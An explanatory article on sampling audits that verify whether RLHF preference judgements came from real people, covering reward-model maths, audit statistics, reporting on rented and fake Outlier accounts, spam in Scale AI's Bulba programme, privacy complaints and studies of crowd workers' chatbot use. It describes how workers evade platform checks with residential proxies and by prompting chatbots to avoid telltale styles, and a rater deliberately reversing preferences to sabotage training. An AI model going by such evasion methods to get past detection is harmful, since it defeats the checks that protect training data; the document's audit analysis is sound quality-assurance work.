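# Sampling audits for verifying that human feedback used in AI training came from real people

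## What it means to verify that feedback came from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's opinions of what the models produce. A developer shows people two answers to the same question, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred one. Developers commonly buy these judgements in bulk from outside companies, and some of the judgements don't come from the people they paid for, because a script picked the answer or somebody else was using the login. A sampling audit estimates what share of a dataset is false in this way by checking a random sample of records through a channel that the seller doesn't control.

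### How judgements train a model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a three-step recipe that goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The developer first trains a model to answer questions, since a raw language model only continues text. The developer then collects preference data, which record which of two or more outputs a rater judged better or what score the rater gave, and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to rate an answer to a question with a single number. In the last step, the main model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No rater takes part in this step. The reward model's scores replace their judgments, so whatever it learned from bad records carries over into the finished product.

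Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't account for who made each choice, so a script's click affects the scores as much as an expert's considered opinion.

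*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors for OpenAI pick a task from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of generated replies. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA asked raters to compare pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged every pair, and the team averaged the three judgements that agreed best. An audit counts entries, each of which is one such recorded judgement. The published dataset has 40,476 pairs, so it is based on more than 120,000 entries.

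### From developer to rater

NVIDIA got those raters through vendors. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding questions, and the translation company Translated supplied those for other languages. Together they supplied more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Vendors may run the work through a labelling platform, a website where raters log in and find tasks. For NVIDIA's previous dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters had their contracts through Scale AI, while the support team of Remotasks, a platform belonging to Scale, handled their complaints. The rater is the person who judges, and the account is the login under which the platform records the judgement. The buyer hopes there is a person behind each account, but that person may not be the account holder, because some account holders rent out their logins.

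The full chain therefore runs from developer to vendor to platform to account to person. In NVIDIA's case, the vendors carried out the ethical review, obtained the raters' consent, and put in place the measures against AI use. NVIDIA received rows of numbers and short comments, which give little indication of their source. Wang and colleagues noticed that raters from Translated mostly gave hedged verdicts near the middle of the scale, while those from Scale AI favoured strong ones. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the multilingual questions may have been easier, but they don't settle which. If a buyer can't tell whether such a difference comes from how the vendor trained its raters or from the difficulty of the questions, it has little hope of telling from the same data who was logged in.

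Lambert puts a smallish contract in this chain at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and adds that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A developer can avoid most of the chain by staying small. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the human part of their preference data with fewer than 20 trained annotators, including several of the paper's authors. Provenance, meaning who made an entry, when and how, is easy to establish in a team of that size. But the team produced only 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, over roughly nine months. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document according to which a single OpenAI project can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the contractors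 he interviewed worked for the vendor Mercor, so that chain includes a vendor too.

### Four claims about an entry

"Real human feedback" can mean several things, and an audit has to know which of them it is testing. An entry is what it purports to be if four claims hold:

1. The person exists.
2. The person is the one the account names.
3. That person made these entries.
4. The judgement was the person's own and not an AI's.

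Verifying that feedback came from people involves checking existence, identity, authorship and own judgement. The obvious test is to contact the person and ask, but this works much better for some of these than for others.

A video call works well for confirming that a rater exists, and the rater can hold up a passport to confirm their identity. The main danger is that a stand-in takes the call in the rater's name, so it matters where the phone number came from.

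Authorship is harder to verify. A rater can say whether they worked on the project in March, what the tasks looked like and roughly what they earned, and the auditor can compare the answers with the account's record. If the account holds 4,000 entries and its owner remembers a single weekend of work, something is wrong. But raters don't remember individual comparisons. Contacting them can establish who did an account's work as a whole, but the auditor can only infer from that who made a particular entry.

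Contacting raters does little to establish whether they used their own judgement. A rater who let a chatbot choose has a strong reason to deny it, and may be the only person who knows. One contractor did admit to Cox that they had used AI on OpenAI work, but they were speaking anonymously and had already lost the job over it. A developer that phones its current raters should expect them to be less candid.

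The data alone can't easily show whether feedback came from a person either. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out that the usual detectors of AI output look for statistical patterns in writing, and a choice between A and B contains no writing. They propose that the buyer have a large language model (LLM) answer some of the same questions, then measure whether raters agree with one another more than the model's answers would explain. Raters who read carefully agree partly for reasons the model misses, while the agreement between raters who copied the model disappears once the calculation accounts for its answers. In tests on two sets of subjective labels, the method worked when the buyer used the same model as the cheaters and the cheating was simple, with a rater sometimes copying the model or clicking at random.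 A rater who forms an opinion first and then decides when to let the AI overrule it is much harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting such cheating "may require substantial ground truth verifications".

Written justifications like NVIDIA's give a detector text to examine, but they don't help much, because a rater can make the choice honestly and have a chatbot write the justification, or write the justification and let a chatbot make the choice.

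An entry is impersonated if someone other than the named rater made it. An entry is fabricated if it records no person's judgement, such as random clicks, a script's output, or AI output passed off as the rater's view. An audit estimates the invalid share, which is the proportion of all entries that are impersonated or fabricated.

Another contractor told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training. Although a real person made these choices, the random ones count as fabricated because they involved no judgement. The sabotage doesn't, because the contractor judged which answer was better and then reported the reverse. A reversed preference misleads a reward model more than a coin toss does, but a provenance audit would be right to pass it, because the audit checks whose opinion it is rather than whether it is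 honest.

### When the rules allow AI help

Whether a judgement counts as the rater's own also depends on what the project permits. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web for facts but prohibited LLM tools. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using LLMs to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team let annotators consult search engines and many frontier models, including GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-R1, under guidelines that varied with the type of task. Annotators had to search the web for factual questions. For code, they instructed an LLM to run the program and verify the result. To save time, the team also had LLMs mark many answers correct or incorrect before an annotator read them. Annotators could not rely entirely on an LLM, and they remained responsible for the final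 decision. The team explicitly calls the result "human annotation" in a parenthesis, presumably because they expected some readers to object.

Two comparisons gave them reason to work this way. In the first, the same annotators labelled three comparable batches of data, and the team measured how much each batch improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Judgements based only on the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Adding LLM-written background notes about each pair raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol with outside tools raised it to 3.2. Reward models trained on the three batches beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be. In the second comparison, people working without LLM tools matched the project's reference labels on 81% of objective questions, compared with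 87% for people and LLMs together. This result is less persuasive because the reference labels came from annotators who had the tools.

Asking Claude which of two answers has its facts right is therefore ordinary diligence at Skywork and a breach of the rules at NVIDIA, so an auditor needs the project's rule in writing before making the first call. The rule also affects which questions are useful. "Did you use a chatbot?" is a meaningful question if raters aren't allowed to use one. Under a protocol like Skywork's, every rater can truthfully say yes, so the auditor would have to ask how often the rater simply accepted the chatbot's judgement, which few people could answer accurately. For such projects, it is probably more sensible to check existence, identity and authorship by contacting raters, and to check whether they used their own judgement, if at all, through logs of tool use.

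### Checking from outside the platform

Out-of-band verification means checking something through a channel that the party under scrutiny does not control. For example, a careful clerk who gets an email announcing a supplier's new bank details calls the number on last year's contract, because a fraudster who sent the email would also answer any reply to it. For preference data, the parties under scrutiny are the supplier of the data and whoever uses the rater's account. A developer might reach the rater through the company that pays out the wages, if that company has confirmed its customer's identity for itself. A list of phone numbers from the vendor is a weaker starting point, and an email address from the account profile is weaker still. Each check leaves the entry confirmed, refuted, or, if nobody could be reached or the evidence was unclear, unresolved.

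Labelling platforms run many checks of their own. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that access to paid work on Scale AI's platform Outlier can come with identity checks and screen monitoring. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this under European data protection law on 27 October 2026. Scale AI rejected them the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Such checks may well stop a lot of fraud, but they aren't out-of-band, because Scale AI operates them, holds the results, and sells the entries whose authenticity they support. The account user can also try to have the right face in front of the camera during a check.

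Human reviewers inside a project have a similar limitation. On the OpenAI projects that Cox looked into, some contractors review the work of others and watch for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes or suspiciously quick completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and warn them not to reveal what made them suspicious. These signs justify a closer look but don't prove AI use. One contractor said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". That is some evidence that the problem exists, but it reveals very little about its size, because it gives no figure for those who weren't caught, and reviewers who follow their suspicions don't look at a representative sample of the work.

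High agreement among raters can't replace an outside check either. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and credit careful recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying judgements. They may be right, but accounts that all copied one chatbot would also agree closely. Zhang and colleagues note that answers obtained from LLMs with little effort are often strongly correlated, sometimes more so than the answers of people who made an effort.

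### What a random sample can support

The population in an audit is the full set of entries that the developer wants to know about. A random sample is a selection in which every entry has the same chance of inclusion. The developer should draw the sample itself, with a random number generator, after delivery, so that nobody further down the supply chain can prepare the entries that will be checked. If x of the n entries checked are found invalid, the estimated share of invalid entries in the population is p̂ = x/n.

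Liu and colleagues provide a real example of such an estimate, although for a different kind of error. LLMs had labelled their preference pairs as objective or subjective, among other things, and the team wanted to know how good the labels were. They drew 500 items at random for human checkers, who rejected the objectivity label in 12.6% of cases, or 63 items. Another draw of 500 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval:

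p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here that gives 12.6% plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, or about 9.7% to 15.5%. The 95% means that if we took many samples and built an interval from each one this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share.

A developer deciding whether to use a dataset mostly cares about the upper end of the interval. A one-sided 95% upper bound gives only that end, and it assigns the whole 5% allowance for error to the case where the true rate is above the bound. It is especially useful when the audit finds nothing wrong, because with x = 0 the formula above gives 0 plus or minus 0, which would mean that a handful of clean checks prove the whole dataset is clean.

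The way out is to start from the probability of a clean sample. If a share p of all entries is invalid, one random entry is valid with probability 1 − p, and n in a row are valid with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean checks the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the checks support the claim that under 1% of entries are invalid, but not the claim that none are. If 0.5% of entries were invalid, 300 draws would still all be clean about 22% of the time. A single invalid entry among the 300 raises the bound to roughly 1.6%, which is one reason financial auditors set the number of checks in advance, based on the highest error rate they could accept.

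The 300 checks are clean only if every entry originally drawn is confirmed, with no replacements. If 15 raters never answer, 5% of the sample is unresolved, and those entries can't be counted as valid. Replacing them with 15 raters who do answer doesn't help, because people who rented out their accounts may be the ones who don't answer.

The bound also depends on the check's sensitivity. If the check catches only a fraction s of invalid entries, the bound grows to about 3/(s × n). A video call might catch nearly all invented raters, in which case 300 clean calls would mean that under about 1% are invented. If the same call caught only one in ten of the raters who let a chatbot decide, 300 clean calls would only support "under about 10%" for that kind of fabrication. One audit can thus give a tight bound on identity and a nearly useless one on own judgement, so the developer should report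 them separately.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in these formulas because a million entries need hardly any more checks than ten thousand. Each draw has a chance p of turning up an invalid entry, and removing 300 entries from a large dataset barely changes that chance. An exact treatment multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of entries in the dataset, but this factor stays close to 1 unless the sample is a sizeable part of the dataset. For an estimated invalid share of 5% and 300 checks, the margin is 2.43 percentage points in a dataset of 10,000 entries and 2.47 in one of 40 million. Raising the number of checks to 1,200 roughly halves both margins. Precision grows with the square root of n, so each further halving requires four times as many phone calls.

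This makes audits cheap for big buyers, but the bound applies only to the population as a whole. If a developer drew 300 entries at random from a dataset like NVIDIA's, where the multilingual part makes up about a fifth of the pairs, about 60 would come from Translated, the vendor for that part. Sixty clean checks give a bound of 3/60, or 5%, for that vendor. To claim "under 1%" for each vendor, the developer would need about 300 clean checks from each.

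The arithmetic also treats each check as independent evidence. But entries from one account tend to be valid or invalid together, so 300 entries from 20 accounts provide much less evidence than 300 entries from 300 accounts. Survey statisticians correct for this with a factor called the design effect.

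## Rented accounts and spam on Scale AI's labelling platforms

Scale AI, which supplied many of NVIDIA's raters, runs several websites where raters find work, including Remotasks and Outlier. Reporters have obtained internal documents about these sites and gone undercover in groups where people trade logins to them. They found both kinds of invalid entry, from contributors who submitted gibberish or chatbot text and from people who worked under someone else's name. Scale AI has responded largely by monitoring its raters more closely. Monitoring is the main alternative to sampling, since a vendor that checks everyone all the time might seem not to need a random sample.

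### The Bulba documents

In June 2025, the month Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, the reporter Sam Blum wrote in the business magazine Inc. about internal documents from Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI systems. The work often required advanced degrees. Landymore, summarising the Inc. report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, writes that contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. Spam is defined in the documents as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

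That definition overlaps only partly with invalid entries. Gibberish and chatbot reasoning both count as fabricated, but incorrect information may come from an honest person who got the chemistry wrong, and it would then pass a provenance audit. The definition also leaves out impersonation, so a good mathematician in Nairobi who works on an Italian's account produces no spam. Even a complete count of Bulba's spam would therefore have mismeasured invalid entries, because it would have included honest mistakes and missed good work done under someone else's name.

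A former Remotasks queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that there had been no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees that clients asked for. The same person recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on them, who then spammed all of the tasks. This is the only figure in the story that looks like a measurement, but it's hard to use because it comes from one person's memory, without the size of the team or the number of entries. Taken literally, it means that nearly everything in that queue was worthless for a while, but other queues may have been much better or just as bad.

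Scale AI's defences were crude. Supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT, which doesn't help when the entry is only a choice between A and B. Memos also called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Some of the spammers Scale AI caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The country bans may have made impersonation worse, because they gave honest Kenyans as well as spammers a reason to look for a login registered elsewhere.

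ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a commentary on the Inc. article, quotes the reply from Scale AI's spokesperson, Joe Osborne. He called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." This could be true even if everything in the documents is true as well. The documents are about what contributors submitted, and Google received what was left after filtering. Let q be the invalid share among submitted entries and s the filter's sensitivity. If the filter passes every valid entry, the invalid share in the delivered data is

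q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

If 30% of submissions were invalid, a filter that caught 90% of them would leave 4.1% of the delivered data invalid, and one that caught 99% would leave 0.4%. That difference would matter a lot to many developers, and Osborne's statement is compatible with either figure. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because it was almost impossible to catch them all. This is only weak evidence against Osborne's statement, because a vendor can pay for an entry and still discard it before delivery. Google could have settled the question by auditing a random sample of the data it received.

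### How an account changes hands

As far as anyone knows, the people who produced the spam in the Bulba documents were using their own logins. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an AlgorithmWatch investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, covers the trade in logins between people. The trade exists because Outlier pays what is customary in each country, so the same hour of work earns more on a Spanish account than on a Kenyan one. A worker in Kenya can buy a European or American account, or the owner of such an account can hire a "tasker", the trade's word for someone who works on another person's login, and split the pay.

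Signing up is largely automatic. The worker submits a name and address, verifies a phone number, provides identity and tax documents, and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. Sellers then advertise the account as "ready to task".

The reporters followed a link in a Facebook post to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", which had about 1,000 members and no apparent connection with the company. They joined as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number. A man calling himself Felix, whose number was Kenyan, wrote that he needed somebody in Spain. He asked for Bartolome's personal details, including his address, and began to register an Outlier account in his name.

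Felix did this through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary home connection, here one in Spain. Labelling platforms can recognise and block the well-known addresses of commercial VPNs, but a residential proxy's address looks like any other household's. The text message from Outlier arrived on Bartolome's phone, and Outlier then asked him to upload a photo ID. The reporters stopped there and broke off contact. Felix had told them that he prepared ten false accounts a day.

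They also tried to buy an account. "Rehan" offered one for $70, including a proxy, and said it paid $35 an hour. Bartolome sent the money through the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, then paid another $30 when Rehan asked for a "fraud extension". Rehan then asked for $50 more, which Bartolome didn't pay, and Bartolome never received the account. The original price was only two hours' pay at the rate Rehan quoted, so either such accounts are very easy to get or, as seems more likely, Rehan had none to sell.

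For the last test, the reporters posed as an account owner. They advertised on Facebook as "Tudor", a Romanian looking for someone to work on his Outlier account for 40% of the earnings. An Indian man replied by offering him an Indian account for $25. Tudor also spoke to six people in Kenya, and the taskers all told him they could get around Outlier's location blocks with residential proxies. Victor showed him a Canadian account. He said he had worked on it the week before and that its owner gave him 50%. Jonathan, from Nairobi, had been solving maths problems on an Italian account, and sent images with dates, project names and the address of the Italian proxy. Mugo, who managed a team of taskers, had no accounts left to offer them. Outlier had blocked 40 of his, and he couldn't work out how it was finding them.

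This evidence has clear limits. The reporters never completed a false registration, logged in to a bought account or watched a tasker submit an entry. Rehan was evidently a swindler, so his claims about pay are weak evidence, and the taskers had reason to exaggerate because they were applying for a job. Victor's and Jonathan's images are better evidence, though images are easy to fake. Mugo's complaint is perhaps the most believable thing the reporters heard, since a man looking for work gains nothing by admitting that he keeps getting caught. If he was telling the truth, one person had run 40 false accounts, but Outlier had found all of them.

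According to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after reporters asked about them. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting duplicate accounts, fraudulent accounts and VPN misuse for years. The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of accounts. A hundred groups the size of Felix's would have 100,000 members in total, but many people probably belong to several, and some members are swindlers like Rehan or undercover reporters. The privacy group noyb estimates that Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, but the number of Facebook groups isn't enough to tell whether the share of rented accounts is negligible or alarming.

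The trade reaches the kind of work that produces preference data. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters contacted over 200 data workers and held more than 50 long interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them were training language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating the outputs of other people's prompts.

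### What an identity check at sign-up establishes

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that "every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work" and that it also used behavioural signals and fraud detection.

Every account in the market could have passed that verification. Suppose Bartolome had gone ahead. He is a real person with his own ID and phone, and if Outlier had asked for a selfie, it would have matched the ID. But once he gave Felix the password, the platform would record choices made by Felix, or by anyone Felix sold the login to, as Bartolome's. The check would show only that a real person of that name was willing to take part on the day of registration. Of the four claims about an entry, a check at sign-up supports the one about existence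 and helps with the one about identity, but it gives no evidence of authorship.

Scale AI repeats its identity checks after contributors sign up. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company and its service providers, including the online identity verification firm Persona, may collect selfies, video and images of government ID at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Repeated checks should work quite well against sold accounts, because the seller has already been paid and may be impossible to find when Persona next checks the account holder's face.

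These checks should work less well against rented accounts, because the owner still gets a share of every payment. Under Tudor's advertised terms, the owner keeps 60%. If the account earned $35 an hour, the owner would get $21 for each hour somebody else worked and would only have to take an occasional selfie. A check that arrives without warning and expires within minutes would be harder to pass, but the owner could still pass it by keeping a phone nearby.

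Account sharing can also be well intentioned. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members in online gig work sometimes take turns on a single account, and that food couriers lend theirs to friends who can't legally work, sometimes for free. Repeated face checks are unlikely to catch relatives who share an account, since the account holder may be in the next room and able to take the check. An audit would still count a sister's entries as impersonated, however carefully she read the answers. She may do just as well as the account holder if the developer wanted attentive readers, but not if it wanted chemists or the opinions of people who live in Spain.

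An auditor who phoned Bartolome and asked only for his name and date of birth would make the same mistake and confirm an account he has never used.

### Raters who admit using chatbots

Even when an account's real owner is doing the tasks, they may be using AI to make the judgments. The forum user Infrapink posted passages from a New Scientist report in which two workers, under false names, admit to having used AI for training tasks. "Alice" feels no guilt about it and says it is easy to avoid detection by telling the chatbot not to use telltale habits, such as too many dashes. "It's only the sloppiest of users that get caught," she says. An extra line in the prompt could therefore defeat part of the checklist that reviewers use on the OpenAI projects Cox described. However, Alice can only speak for herself, and she doesn't know how many careful users have lost their accounts.

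"Bob" used AI against the rules in his first role at Outlier, which then promoted him to a job catching others who did the same. He did this partly by reviewing screenshots from Hubstaff, a program that captures the worker's desktop at random intervals. Bob said management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning" of AI help. If the rule changed from month to month or between managers, an auditor would need to know which version applied on the date of each sampled entry.

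The pay scheme may encourage shortcuts too. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) reports that Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, told Reuters that workers he interviewed had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks within 24 hours. A rater who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task, and one who worked 16 would have less than five. That is enough time for some tasks, but if raters have to read two long answers, compare them and write a justification, the bonus gives them good reason to get help from a chatbot or another person.

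Two anonymous confessions, like the contractor's admission to Cox, show that this happens but not how often. Estimates of its frequency have to come from researchers who have measured AI use among crowd workers on other platforms.

The reporting on account trading and spam doesn't give the share of entries that were invalid either. The Bulba story reports 800 spammers but no total. AlgorithmWatch has a handful of conversations, Business Insider has a count of Facebook groups, and Scale AI's replies to reporters mention safeguards but give no rate. A buyer could use a published figure only if it came with how many delivered entries the checkers examined, how they chose them, and how many they could not resolve.

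### Monitoring every rater

With screenshots like Bob's, the platform collects evidence on everyone all the time instead of sampling. Scale AI has since described its own version in a notice dated 19 August 2026, which Popular AI summarises. On monitored projects, the monitoring tool captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications and private messages. Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. The tool doesn't use the webcam or microphone, and it records keystrokes only when they appear on the screen.

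Monitoring has a big advantage over an audit because it covers everybody, so it can remove bad accounts as it finds them and may deter people from trying. A random sample of 300 entries might turn up six bad accounts and leave thousands of others in place. There are signs that monitoring works to some extent. Mugo lost his 40 accounts, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun to ban significantly more people and to investigate the groups on Facebook.

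The screen images don't show who is using the computer. They can reveal that a rater pasted the question into ChatGPT in another tab, but not that a rater read it aloud to a phone, and a tasker who works honestly on a rented login produces ordinary images. Typing habits might in principle reveal that one person has taken over from another. In Felix's scheme, though, the owner never does any work, so the system would have no earlier pattern to compare with the tasker's.

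The short storage period also limits what an outside auditor can do with the images. If deliveries are weekly and the developer draws its sample after delivery, Scale AI may already have deleted the images for entries from the start of the week. A developer that wants to see them would need a contract requiring Scale AI to keep them longer, which would intrude further on raters' privacy.

### When a flag is wrong

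Monitoring produces flags, which are automatic signs of possible fraud, such as odd timing or a suspicious internet address, but aren't proof on their own. According to the notice, automatic detections can lead Scale AI to suspend an account or withhold payment, in severe cases based on a single image.

A small error rate per image adds up quickly at one image a minute. A rater who works 20 hours a week generates about 1,200 images. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on only one image in 100,000, and its mistakes are independent. An honest rater then has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm each week, and about a 45% chance over 50 weeks. The real error rate could be far lower or higher, and contributors can't work it out from the notice as Popular AI describes it.

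The other problem is that most people aren't cheating. The specificity of a check is the share of valid cases that it passes. Imagine a system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity that judges 900,000 accounts, roughly the number noyb attributes to Outlier:

| Invalid accounts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (9,000) | 8,100 | 8,910 | 52% |
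| 5% (45,000) | 40,500 | 8,550 | 17% |

If one account in a hundred is invalid, more than half of the people this system flags have done nothing wrong. Having a person review each flag would reduce the harm, but reviewers who see only the same screen images will tend to repeat the system's mistakes. The student who reported more bans did not say how many of the banned contributors had broken a rule. A contributor who is wrongly banned can lose both the work and the money already earned.

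For a developer who wants to know the invalid share, there is a further difficulty. If p is the share of accounts that are invalid, the share that the system flags is

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

In the first row of the table, this comes to about 1.9%. A platform with no invalid accounts would also flag 1.9% if the specificity were 98.1% instead of 99%. So a vendor that reports flagging 1.9% of its accounts has told the buyer almost nothing, unless it also knows how often its flags are wrong and how many invalid accounts they miss. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts by some other means. A vendor that monitors every account therefore still needs a sampling audit to interpret its flag rate.

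### The privacy complaints against Scale AI

Scale AI's extensive data collection has also brought it into conflict with privacy campaigners. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announced the five complaints of 27 October, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. The group prepared them with the French association Intérêt à Agir, the security researchers of Reversing.Works, and DiPLab, the research programme for which Le Bonniec works. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), one complaint each went to the French, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities, and two went to the Austrian authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a main establishment in the EU usually deals with a single lead authority. Scale AI has no such establishment, so each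 worker complained in their own country, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

The first of the complaints' three accusations is that outside companies' tracking software runs on workers' devices while they work. Up to 19 trackers follow a worker, according to filings that Reuters saw, and DiPLab found that the records could be turned into a video replaying an entire work session. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch worker's network traffic record from 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and the analytics company Fullstory, among others. It also describes the French complaint, which alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent requests every few seconds.

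The second accusation is that Persona's face and ID checks were invasive and were repeated without explanation. The third is that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and never got an answer. This is a particular problem for anyone wrongly banned, who can hardly contest the decision without seeing what it was based on.

The evidence for the tracking is fairly concrete. A record of network traffic shows which companies a browser contacted, but not what they did with the information or whether the worker had agreed. Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, an independent measurement, found Fullstory on about 51% of the pages it observed on the site, Facebook's tracker on 51% and TikTok's on 47%. These figures cover the whole site, including public pages, so they don't confirm that the trackers ran during paid work.

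DiPLab's wider findings about working conditions are based on about 35 interviews in 13 European countries, traffic analysis with 11 workers, and 94 instruction manuals, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, a summary that ChatGPT-6 wrote. If that is right, the report can show that certain practices exist, but its participants weren't a random sample of Outlier's workforce, so it can't show how common those practices are, a statistical limitation that the platform's customers also face.

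Some of the disputed tracking has nothing to do with fraud. A TikTok advertising tracker, for example, doesn't help identify who made an entry, so a vendor could drop it without weakening its checks. But a platform would lose real protection if it gave up Persona's face scans or the monthly, weekly or minute-by-minute evidence of who is working. Scale AI rejected all the complaints as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people correctly, and that contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves on the projects that use it.

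Scale AI's public reply also stressed that contributors consent. Popular AI points out that in the screen-monitoring notice, the company says it relies on its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, not on consent. Consent would be hard to rely on because the law requires that people give it freely, and contributors who refuse monitoring can't start or continue a paid session on a project that requires it, though they can still work on others. To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors, so the authorities may have to consider whether it could control fraud with less data. As of 3 November 2026, no authority had found that the company broke the law.

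Scale AI isn't unusual in letting monitoring data reach other companies. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms, and all nine shared identifying details, such as workers' names and email addresses, with third parties, including Facebook and Google in some cases.

A sampling audit also intrudes on people's privacy. It intrudes more on each person it selects than an automatic screenshot does, because a stranger calls them and asks about their work, and it costs far more per person. But an audit of 300 raters on a platform of 900,000 would involve only one in 3,000. Scale AI's privacy policy already allows the company to share contributors' names, locations and qualifications with customers to show that it has confirmed the contributors' identity. A developer could ask for the names behind the entries it has sampled, but it would still need its own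 way to reach those people.

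## Measuring AI use among crowd workers with text classifiers

Since 2023, several research teams have tried to measure how often crowd workers use AI for their tasks. They have mostly studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post small paid jobs, and Prolific, which recruits people for academic studies and sometimes for preference data. Their estimates range from 0% to 84%, depending on the platform, the task and the detection method. The studies usually count any help from a chatbot, including polishing a worker's own sentences, so their estimates cover more than fabricated entries. None of them studied raters working for a commercial vendor like Scale AI.

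### The 2023 study on Mechanical Turk

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The task is tedious for people but easy for ChatGPT. Crowd workers had done the same task for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed, so the team also had summaries that people had certainly written. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, and the team kept 46 after removing duplicates.

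Ready-made detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries the team had generated with ChatGPT, so the team trained its own classifier. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 of the old summaries, and the AI examples were 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. On texts held back from training, the classifier was right 99% of the time, or 97% when the training data included no summaries of the same abstract.

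For each new summary, the classifier gives a probability that AI wrote it. Counting every summary above 50% as AI-written gives 21 out of 46, or 46%. Counting only those above 98% gives 15, or 33%. The range in the study's headline estimate, 33–46%, therefore comes from the choice of cut-off and leaves out the uncertainty from having so few summaries. The 95% intervals are 31% to 61% for the higher figure and 20% to 45% for the lower one.

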